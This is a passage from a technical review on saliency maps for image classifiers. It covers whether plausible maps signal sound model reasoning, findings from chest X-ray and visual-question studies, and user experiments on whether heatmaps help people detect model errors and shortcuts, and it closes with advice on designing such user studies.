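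The real data fit this explanation fairly well. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, the typical AUROC of enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, much closer together than the pooled values of 0.484 and 0.618. Labels and equipment may also have contributed. The NIH labels came from written reports and contain errors, so some apparent false alarms were probably real findings. In Hanoi, five radiologists agreed on each label, and all the X-rays were taken from the same direction. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change between the hospitals, so the reversal wasn't limited to Grad-CAM.

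Refitting the detector with labelled X-rays from Hanoi corrected the direction but didn't measurably improve the detection of wrong flags. Local fitting did improve the detection of missed findings, raising the AUROC at Stanford by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. Missed findings tended to have more concentrated maps than correct negatives, as one would expect if the network had found real evidence but too little to report it. Maps can therefore help detect missed findings once a hospital has its own labelled cases, though Chapagai and colleagues think those cases would be better used to adjust the thresholds and confidence scores.

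### Maps that rearrange the class score

For some networks, mathematics explains part of why the map adds so little. The convolutional network in this study ends with a 10 by 10 grid of cells, each holding 1,024 values. To score a finding $c$, it averages each value over the grid, multiplies the averages by learned weights $w_{kc}$, and adds a constant $b_c$. If $A_k(u,v)$ is the $k$th value in cell $(u,v)$ and the grid has $HW$ cells, the score is

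$$z_c = b_c + \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v).$$

The class activation map is the inner sum, taken separately for each cell:

$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}\,A_k(u,v), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c).$$

Weighting and averaging can be done in either order, so the score determines the map's total. Suppose a map of four cells has the values 4, 2, 2 and 0, and the constant is −1. The average is 2, so the score is 1. Another X-ray whose map has the values 2, 2, 2 and 2 gets the same score, because its map contains the same amount of evidence, spread differently.

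For networks of this kind, Grad-CAM gives the same map, apart from scale, with negative values set to zero. A doctor who sees a high score and a bright map therefore doesn't have two independent signs that the finding is real. The map also shows where the evidence lies, and for flags this location was almost unrelated to the network's confidence. But a confident false alarm is usually caused by something in the chest that resembles disease, so its evidence lies in the same region as a correct flag's. The transformer's final layers work differently, but its maps were no better at revealing errors.

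The study doesn't rule out that a finer measure than enrichment would work, since enrichment treats a map on the wrong lung the same as a map on the lesion. When the convolutional network correctly detected a finding on a Stanford X-ray, Grad-CAM's brightest point lay on the annotated lesion 68.7% of the time, compared with 54.1% for all annotated findings, including those it missed. That suggests some link between correct detection and a map that points to the lesion. For the transformer, however, the rate was lower for correct detections (15.1%) than for all annotated findings (36.8%).

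### When a plausible map goes with a correct answer

Plausibility and correctness may be related only when the maps are faithful. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) tested this in *VISFIS* with models that answer questions about images. One of their datasets, CLEVR-XAI, consists of computer-generated scenes in which the relevant objects are known for every question. They measured plausibility by the rank correlation between the map and the annotation, and faithfulness by sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

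Across models, plausibility was only weakly related to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.14 and a margin of error of 0.19. Ying and colleagues then sorted the maps for 4 million individual predictions by faithfulness. Among the most faithful maps, the chance that the prediction was correct rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible maps to about 90% for the most plausible. Among the least faithful maps, plausibility had almost no relation to correctness.

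This result would be expected if the models' correct answers usually came from using the right objects. A map's agreement with the annotation is informative only if the map is faithful, because an unfaithful map can agree or disagree regardless of which objects the model used. The study measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, and the relation may not be causal. For example, easy questions might lead to both correct answers and maps that match the annotation.

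The chest X-ray study could have missed such a relation, because it did not sort individual maps by faithfulness and its annotation covered the whole chest. Its networks passed the model randomisation test, but the test can't show which individual maps are accurate.

Ying and colleagues also tried to measure soundness more directly, with three "right for the right reason" scores. These record:

- how often the model is right when it sees only the parts people marked as important;
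- how confident it is when it sees only the unimportant parts;
- how often its answer stays the same when the unimportant parts change.

The three scores did not help predict a model's accuracy on shifted data, where the mix of questions differs from training. They should have helped if they capture sound reasoning. A model's accuracy on ordinary test questions had a correlation of 0.863 with its accuracy on the shifted questions. Predictions that also used the three scores had a correlation of 0.852. Adding measures of the maps' plausibility and faithfulness gave 0.861. Only the model's average confidence helped, raising the correlation to 0.907, but it did not help for a second type of model.

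These scores may be poor measures of soundness. Training a model on random parts of images, without human annotations, raised its accuracy on the marked parts from 48.8% to 73.6%. Training it on the parts people had marked raised it only slightly further, to 76.9%. Much of the score may therefore reflect the model's familiarity with incomplete images. The shifted test may also have been unsuitable, because it changed how question wording related to the answers. A model could use all the right objects and still rely too much on the wording. The result is a good reason not to use these scores to predict performance on new data, but it doesn't show that sound reasoning makes no difference to that performance.

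### Training a model to produce plausible maps

If plausible maps accompanied good reasoning, rewarding a model for plausible maps might improve it. Early attempts seemed to work. On a test of visual questions whose answer patterns differ from those in training, an ordinary model answered 40.1% correctly. A model trained with HINT, a method that encourages sensitivity to the regions people marked, reportedly answered 46.7% correctly.

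But *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) replaced the human annotations with random ones and got similar results. The improvement persisted even when the random regions changed on every pass through the training data, so the model could not have learned to look at any particular place. The extra training task seems to have helped by disrupting shortcuts such as memorising common answers, rather than by teaching the model where to look.

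*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that these methods were never tested fairly. Many of the training and test questions concerned objects that were missing from the visual information given to the model. The usual way of matching annotations to detected objects also marked too many objects as relevant. In one dataset, matching by position gave an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question, while matching by meaning gave 2.6. If more than half of the objects marked as relevant were irrelevant, the similar results from random annotations are less surprising.

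VisFIS, Ying and colleagues' training method, seems to benefit from human annotations. It trains models on both map agreement and the three "right reason" behaviours. On the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions, accuracy was 36.8% for the ordinary model, 43.8% for VisFIS with human annotations, and 33.3% for VisFIS with random annotations.

However, the VisFIS model's maps were less plausible than the ordinary model's. Their average correlation with the annotations was 0.23, compared with 0.29. Training only for agreement raised the correlation to 0.37, but the resulting model was less accurate than the VisFIS model on the shifted questions, at 41.6%. So the most accurate model did not have the most plausible maps, even though human annotations had improved it.

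*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Its saliency method estimates how much each part of the image contributes to the answer through the written reasoning. During training, the model writes eight responses to each question and learns to favour those with higher rewards. One part of the reward is for a correct answer, one is for the required format, and the third equals the share of the saliency map inside a box that people drew around the relevant evidence.

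On test questions with such boxes, the brightest point of the map fell inside the box 24.5% of the time for the original 7-billion-parameter model, 38.6% after the full training, and 32.6% after the same kind of training without the map reward. The map reward also raised average performance on nine benchmarks by 1.5%. A version trained only on the map reward, with no feedback on whether its answers were correct, came within 0.6% of the full version.

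These gains suggest that rewarding map agreement can be useful, but they don't establish why. The main experiments didn't include training with random boxes, so they can't rule out the explanation that undermined the earlier methods. Gong and colleagues describe agreement with the boxes as a sign of faithful reasoning, but it measures plausibility. They tested their saliency method with deletion and insertion on a 3-billion-parameter model that hadn't been trained for agreement, and it did about as well as or better than rival methods. A model trained to get a high map score may learn to produce maps that match the boxes without changing what it relies on, so the maps need another faithfulness test after training. Altering the evidence inside and outside the boxes would help show whether training had changed what the model relies on.

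### What the pattern supports

None of these studies compares models that differ in soundness but match in size, design and accuracy. The closest evidence comes from experiments with planted shortcuts, such as the coloured squares that Bang and colleagues used when training digit networks. Maps highlighted the digit far more often for the network that did not need the square. A sounder model can therefore have more plausible maps, if the saliency method detects the difference.

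That condition explains much of the mixed evidence. A map's plausibility depends on what the model relied on and how well the saliency method captures it, and changing the network can affect both. Faithfulness depends on whether a single value for each part of the image can describe the model's computation. Describing it this way seems to get harder as networks become deeper and more accurate, whether or not they use the right evidence.

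A model's size and accuracy are therefore poor reasons to expect a better map. A more plausible map is also weak evidence that a model is sounder, unless the map has passed a separate test of faithfulness. The VisFIS results suggest that if a map has passed such a test and highlights the wrong evidence, there is good reason to doubt the model's answer.

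## What people learn about a model from its maps

A faithful map that shows a model relying on the wrong evidence can protect people only if they notice the problem and act on it. Most experiments testing whether people do this are from before 2025, and their classifiers are now dated. But the results depend at least as much on how people read a map as on the classifier, and two newer experiments, from 2025 and 2026, broadly agree with them.

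### Trust in a model with a faulty map

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas had 1,058 online participants guess people's ages from photos. Some guessed unaided. Others first saw a fairly accurate model's guess, either alone or with one of three kinds of saliency map. The "strong" maps, made with Integrated Gradients, explained the model that had made the guess and mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face. The "spurious" maps came from another model, trained on photos in which background brightness revealed the person's age, and often marked the background. The "random" maps marked blobs near the edge of the photo.

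| Group | Average error (years) | Rating of the maps (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 10.0 | – |
| Model's guess only | 8.4 | – |
| Guess and strong map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The groups that saw maps did not differ significantly from one another or from the group that saw only the model's guess, even though the experiment, with about 83 participants per group, had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year. Introducing the model as a fallible teammate called Pat worked as well as the strong maps.

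Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses stayed to the model's. The faulty maps did not significantly lower trust, even on photos where the model's guess was far off. The uncertainty ranges do not rule out a sizeable effect, since the random maps could have moved people's guesses up to 1.5 years further from the model's.

One participant who saw random maps wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but that its age guesses sounded mostly right. This was a sensible reaction, because every guess came from the accurate model and the instructions described how well it performed. Anyone who rejected its guesses because of a faulty map would have misjudged the model. People might respond differently to a faithful map of a bad model.

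Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested that more dangerous case in a randomised study of hospital clinicians, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the nine came without model input, to provide a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023).

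Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), reports that a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4% over the baseline. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not make up for the harm.

The explanations did reveal the bad reasoning. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to recognise that the model had relied on bone density, know that this was irrelevant to the diagnosis, and set the prediction aside. At most seven cases came with predictions, so clinicians had little to learn from. The students who lost trust in Ribeiro and colleagues' snow classifier had an easier job because the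 bad evidence was easy to recognise.

### Spotting wrong outputs

*HIVE* tested whether maps help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. Its 19 experiments, with 50 participants each, covered Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation. Many used photos of birds from 200 species and left out the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, people saw a single output with its Grad-CAM map and judged whether the output was correct. They believed 72.4% of the correct outputs and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The maps made almost no difference to which outputs people believed.

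In another task, people saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible species side by side and had to pick the correct species. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Answers to a further question help to explain this drop. Participants correctly identified the species the network had chosen 69.2% of the time when the network was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. They seem to have learned something from the maps about what the network preferred but nothing about whether it was right, which can happen even when a map is faithful.

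*HIVE* compared people's performance with chance and had no control group working without maps. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included one. Its 320 online participants saw photos with a network's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was correct. The network had mislabelled two thirds of the photos in the pool, and the researchers had subtly altered half of the mislabelled photos to fool it.

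Some participants saw one additional aid. One group saw a Grad-CAM map, and another saw a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the label's score. A third group saw a decoy map from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the network. The last group saw the three most similar training photos with the same label.

| Additional aid | Accuracy on everyday photos | Accuracy on dog breeds |
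|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday photos, the three kinds of map did not differ significantly, and similar photos worked better than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and similar photos both made people perform significantly worse.

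The results for maps look better when Nguyen and colleagues leave out the altered photos and weight the rest by how often each kind occurs. On everyday photos, a program that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with maps did 6 to 8 points better than the program. But the people with maps include those who saw the decoy, so much of the gain may not have come from information about the network. On dog breeds, people did worse than the program whether or not they had maps.

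Specialists may not gain much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. The three conditions also came one after another, so practice may have contributed to both increases.

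### Predicting what the model will do

People might learn how a model works without being able to tell when it is wrong. Forward simulation, which asks people to predict the model's outputs, is a more direct test of whether they have learned how it works.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photos. For each photo, participants could study 12 similar examples: six where the network had correctly found the animal, three where it had missed it, and three where it had reported an animal that was not there. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for the examples.

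Participants who saw the maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Both groups did worse than someone who always answered "yes", who would have scored 71% because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photos.

Most of the participants' mistakes came from expecting the network to be right. They predicted a correct output 67.3% of the time, but the network was correct on only 42.9% of the photos. They predicted fewer than half of its errors.

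The maps had a stronger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. With maps, 83.9% of those features were on or near the animal, such as its ears or a saddle, compared with 54.6% without maps. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that this may not be an improvement. A map can't single out a property of the whole photo, such as its contrast, so it may draw attention away from such properties even when they influence the network.

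Colin and colleagues found a much larger benefit on one task and none on another. Each of their three tasks had about 240 participants, in eight groups of around 30. Participants studied five images with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images, and repeated this twice.

The first network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half of each network's outputs were wrong, so participants could not succeed just by identifying the animal.

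The table gives the usefulness score for three saliency methods and for the control maps that did not depend on the network. A score above 1 means the maps helped.

| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

By the last round of the husky task, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the network correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. Three methods also helped significantly on the leaves, but none of the six methods tested helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, citing the low control score on the husky task. The drop is small, though, and on the leaves the control maps scored slightly above 1.

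They think the fox maps failed because a map shows where the network found its evidence but not what the evidence was. If the map marks the ears, a viewer still does not know whether their shape or width mattered. This explanation is supported by the finding that maps were less useful when the regions they marked looked similar in the two classes. Simpler maps were not consistently more useful, so visual clutter does not seem to be the main problem.

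### Choosing between models

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) had people with machine learning experience compare two networks meant to detect trains and buses. One was trained on correctly labelled photos. The other was trained on photos in which cars, vans and trucks replaced the trains and buses, so it had become a car detector. Participants studied 32 examples, then judged which network was more likely to be right about each of 12 new photos.

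Besides SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, Im and colleagues tested artificial "oracle" maps, which they drew using simple rules. The difference between the two networks' oracle maps always indicated the right answer, so anyone who worked out the rules could answer every question correctly. But people who had these maps throughout were right only 75.6% of the time, compared with 67.8% for people without maps. They interpreted the maps very differently from one another.

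None of the maps made a significant difference. But the experiment had only 42 usable participants, about six in each of seven groups, and the margins of error were around 10 percentage points. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps only while studying scored 80.0%, while those who also saw them during the test scored 48.9%. With groups this small, even that gap could be due to chance, and a useful effect could easily go undetected.

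The participants' descriptions suggest that maps can reveal a pattern or hide it. Of those who saw oracle maps, 41.7% mentioned how one network responded to cars, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with real maps. In a second task, people predicted whether blurring part of a photo would change a network's output. If the network had found no train or bus in the original photo, blurring did not change its answer. Of the people without maps, 83.3% noticed this, compared with 12.5% of those with real maps. The 83.3% is probably five people out of six, so this is only weak evidence that maps distract people from simple patterns in the outputs.

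### Shortcuts nobody mentioned

An engineer who already suspects a shortcut can look for it on the map. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the harder case, where the engineer does not know which shortcut to look for.

They planted one of three shortcuts in the training images: a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Each shortcut appeared with only one label. To check whether a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to new images and counted how often the model switched to that label. They classified a model as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut and label.

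Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants looked at the outputs of dog breed classifiers and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend each model. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw another type of explanation, and the rest saw only the outputs. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and didn't warn the other.

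No explanation helped people detect that a model relied on a shortcut unless they were warned. Even then, only TCAV helped, and only for visible shortcuts. TCAV measures how strongly a concept that the user names, such as stripes, affects the output. The SmoothGrad maps did not help even the people who knew what to look for.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps by computer, and the comparison suggests some reasons for these results. Maps of images without the shortcut did not reliably distinguish models that used it from normal ones. When an image contained the shortcut, the maps sometimes marked it even for models that did not use it. Clark and colleagues later found the same with watermarks. The maps could reveal a visible tag when the researchers knew to look for it, but were less effective for a blurred background.

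*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Its evidence is a computed score rather than a user experiment. The score can show that an explanation contains some trace of a shortcut, but people may still overlook that trace.

People sometimes find a shortcut by themselves, as many of Ribeiro and colleagues' students did. The husky task in Colin and colleagues' experiment, which had a proper comparison group, supports this. A background of snow or grass is large and easy to name, and it appears in every photo. Participants also only had to imitate the network's rule, whereas those in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment had to notice something odd, decide that it was a fault and let it change their recommendation.

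### Whether computed scores predict human benefit

User studies are slow and expensive, so researchers usually compare saliency methods by deletion or localisation scores. That would be reasonable if methods with better scores also helped people more.

Earlier studies found at most a weak relation between automatic scores for explanations and results from human participants. Nguyen and colleagues found that three localisation scores, including the pointing game and IoU, correlated poorly with how accurately people judged the network's labels. *HIVE* found a correlation close to zero between localisation scores and people's confidence in an output. Colin and colleagues found a weak, possibly negative relation between deletion scores and usefulness. The negative relation may not be real, since it rests on only six methods per task, but they found no sign of the positive relation that researchers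 assume when they use these scores.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*. Their analysis covered 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from one of three methods. In each of 12 rounds, participants looked at photos of one class alongside the maps for those photos, estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified that class correctly, and predicted which of six other photos it would get right.

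| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Share of map on the object (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

People did best with Grad-CAM, although its advantage over guided backpropagation was significant only for the accuracy estimates. Guided backpropagation had the best result on four of the seven computed scores. It had failed the model randomisation test, so it should not be surprising that it wasn't the most useful method despite its good scores. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods. The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the maps helped.

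Kares and colleagues also checked whether people's estimates were better for classes whose maps had better scores. Estimates were better for classes with better deletion scores when the maps came from guided backpropagation or LIME, and for classes with better localisation scores when they came from Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation. But with LIME, estimates were worse for classes with better insertion scores. These relations are hard to interpret because there were only 12 classes, and they differed in more than their maps. For example, someone who expects the network to be accurate on everything will be nearly right about the easy classes, and those classes may also have maps with better scores.

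Another weakness of comparing real methods is that people may do better with one because of how its maps look. Grad-CAM, for example, produces soft blobs, while guided backpropagation produces fine outlines. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this by changing only how correct the map was. They used time series, curves that show a value changing over time, because people can often guess how a classifier will label a photo without a map. They also simulated the classifier, so they knew the right map and could set each heatmap's correctness exactly.

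Each curve was a random line with either a peak added, which meant class A, or a valley, which meant class B. The line had natural bumps of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap showed where it was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so the heatmap alone could not reveal the class. Baer and colleagues made heatmaps less correct by moving the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the right one by 85%, 70% or 55%.

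Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps of one level of correctness. They practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the simulated AI's decision for 20 more, with the heatmap but no feedback. Guessing would give an average accuracy of .500.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | .625 | 17 of 51 |
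| 70% | .544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | .525 | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data are compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of almost 15 percentage points. Going from 70% to 55% made little difference. Baer and colleagues interpret this pattern as a threshold, but accuracy at 70% was already so close to chance that it could hardly fall further.

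Even among the 51 participants who saw 100% correct heatmaps, only 23 scored at least .800, and some stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule correctly. Participants' impressions of their own understanding were also unreliable. Of those with the least correct heatmaps, 37% said they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect ones. This fits the earlier finding by Chu and colleagues that people rated random maps only slightly lower than real ones.

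The experiment can't show whether people benefit from a heatmap that accurately reflects bad reasoning, because the simulated AI always followed the true rule. A correct heatmap was therefore accurate about both the AI and the task. Baer and colleagues propose varying these two kinds of accuracy separately in future work.

Their result is compatible with the poor record of computed scores. They knew exactly how correct each heatmap was, whereas a deletion score is only an estimate. The real methods in the other experiments may also have differed too little in faithfulness for people to notice. More faithful maps can therefore help people, but a better deletion score is weak evidence that a map will help them.

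### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what people already know. When they can recognise the object in a photo, they can often judge a label without a map, so the map adds little. When they can't tell two dog breeds apart, a map that highlights the dog doesn't teach them the difference. Maps did help with the leaves, which were just as unfamiliar. Participants in that task had to learn which label the network would give, rather than which was correct, and the maps could direct them to details such as the veins and edges while they studied the network's outputs.

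Whether the model is sound also matters, because people tend to assume that a model uses the evidence they would use. Suppose a test has four photos: two huskies on snow, one husky on grass and one empty snowfield. A viewer without maps predicts that the model will answer "husky" whenever there is a husky. These predictions are right for all four photos with the sound husky model, but for only two with the shortcut model. A viewer who has learned from the true maps predicts all four answers correctly with either model.

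The usefulness score is therefore 1 for the sound model's maps and 2 for the shortcut model's, although both sets are exact. A score of 1 can mean either that the maps are poor or that the model already behaves as people expect. This may help explain why the largest benefit in Colin and colleagues' experiment came from the network that relied on the background.

A map of an unsound model is not always useful. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians saw maps of a biased model and did not benefit from them. They had to judge patients, whereas the husky participants only had to learn how the network behaved. The clinicians also saw few predictions from which to learn that the model was biased. And a medical image contains many things that could plausibly matter, so a highlighted bone may look less like a mistake than highlighted snow does.

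## How to design a user study that separates the map from the model

When people rate a saliency map as poor, they may be judging the saliency method or the model it describes. An exact map of the shortcut husky model looks wrong to anyone who knows what a husky is, so a low rating would reflect a flaw in the model rather than an error in the map. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, warn that the quality of the model can skew an evaluation, and that researchers rarely acknowledge this. They add that people may reject a correct explanation because they misunderstand the subject themselves.

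Researchers still ask people which map they prefer. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw a photo with its correct label and chose the heatmap that gave the "clearest and most accurate explanation". They could judge clarity, but because they didn't know what the model had relied on, they could judge accuracy only by whether the map marked what they expected.

### Ratings of three differently trained networks

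In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tried to get better maps by changing how they trained the network while keeping the saliency method the same. They trained one network in the ordinary way and a second with adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes chosen to fool the network. The third had adversarial training plus an added block that blurs the network's internal grids.

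Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision viewed plain gradient maps from all three networks for 20 small images, without being told which network each map came from. They rated from 1 to 5 whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. The table shows their ratings beside the same networks' results on CIFAR-10, one of the study's two image collections.

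| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy on images altered to fool the network | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Faithfulness score (ROAD, higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The ratings are good evidence that the students preferred the maps from the adversarially trained networks. When they saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the third network's map easiest to understand, and only 15% chose the ordinary network's.

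The ratings can't show whether the students were responding to better evidence, a tidier picture or both, because the network changed along with the map. Some students complained that the ordinary network's maps highlighted irrelevant pixels, but that could be a fault in the network. A gradient shows how the score responds to tiny changes in the image, and tiny changes were enough to ruin this network's accuracy. A map with bright pixels scattered all over the image may therefore accurately show what a fragile network is sensitive to.

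The ratings also can't show that the trust was deserved. The students put more trust in networks that make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. Those networks resist attacks far better, so the extra trust might be reasonable where attacks are likely, but the maps didn't show the students either kind of accuracy. The faithfulness scores barely differ, and comparing them between networks is risky. The experiment had no group without maps and no decoy maps, so equally tidy pictures unrelated to the network might have received the same ratings.

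### Crossing two models with three displays

Researchers can separate the map's influence from the model's by varying the two independently. Bhusal and colleagues let them vary together. In their age-guessing experiment, Chu and colleagues used a single accurate model and showed its guesses beside good and faulty maps.

A crossed design uses a sound model and an unsound one, and presents each with no map, a faithful map or a decoy map. The two models must be equally accurate on the images people see. Otherwise, people could recognise the unsound model by its mistakes, and researchers would wrongly attribute this to the maps.

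Suppose participants decide whether they would accept a model for use. The figures in this table are invented.

| Display | Accept the sound model | Accept the unsound model | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Faithful map | 80% | 45% | 62.5% | 35 points |
| Decoy map | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

As in the earlier example of reliance on the husky models, the decoy does better on average, and only the gap shows that the faithful map helps people tell the models apart.

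Testing either model alone would mislead the researcher. With only the sound model, the faithful map and the decoy tie at 80%, and both seem to help. With only the unsound model, the faithful map gets the lowest acceptance of the three, so the researcher could blame it for the model's faults, as can happen in a rating study. Because the decoy also raises acceptance of the sound model from 70% to 80%, a sensible-looking picture is enough to produce that rise, and the rise is no evidence that people used the information in the faithful map.

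A real experiment produced a result similar to the decoy's. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) cites a study by Lai and Tan in which explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's predictions, whether right or wrong. Participants' decisions still improved overall because the AI was much better at the task than they were.

### Experiments that come close

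*The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (Shafti, Derks and colleagues, 2022) used a crossed design with tabular data instead of images. Participants predicted pupils' grades with help from a good or a poor neural network. They saw no explanation, a LIME explanation of the network they were working with, or one of the other network. Those with the good network made significantly smaller errors after seeing its prediction, while those with the poor network did not. But the two networks differed in accuracy, and participants saw the right answers during training, so they could have learned which network to trust without any explanation.

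In the closest experiment on images, Adebayo and colleagues asked people whether they would recommend dog breed classifiers, some of which relied on a planted shortcut. The table gives the median recommendation on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
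| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the SmoothGrad maps were ineffective, because a rating of 3 is not a clear rejection of a model. The maps look slightly better when judged by the gap between the two models' ratings, which was one point with the maps. The influential training images made unwarned participants more cautious about both models. In a study that tested only shortcut models, that general caution could have looked like success.

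A one-point gap may still be noise. Among the participants who received a warning but no explanation, the shortcut model had the higher median. The experiment also had no decoy, so it can't show whether the content of the maps mattered.

The maps may have given people little information about whether a model relied on the planted text tag. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely the SmoothGrad maps resembled a map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. On dog photos with the tag, the average was 0.76 for models that relied on it and 0.73 for normal models, so even a careful viewer would struggle to tell those maps apart.

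The crossed design therefore needs a map that the researchers know to be faithful. If they have planted the model's reasoning and checked that the model uses it, they can draw this map themselves, much as Im and colleagues drew their oracle maps. They can then add the output of a real saliency method as a fourth display. If people succeed with the drawn map but fail with the method's map, the saliency method is probably at fault. If they fail with both, the problem is more likely to be how people read heatmaps.

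Sokol and Vogt similarly recommend checking the content of an explanation by computation and testing its presentation on people, just as programmers test the parts of a program before the whole.

### Choosing images and tasks

People can often guess a model's answer from an ordinary photo, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from the map. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* by inventing two animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Both are made of eight blocks but differ in the position of their legs. Participants can learn the difference in a few minutes, but they have no prior expectations about what a model should use.

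In some pictures the legs are in between, and there the animal's colour helps to predict the label, so a network can benefit from using colour too. Sixt and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and confirmed that their network used colour. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of the network's answers, compared with 7.1% for colour and 2.6% for the background, which predicted nothing. The direction of the change separated colour from background more clearly. Changing the colour shifted the network's score consistently one way, and a straight line explained 75% of the variation, compared with less than 1% for the background.

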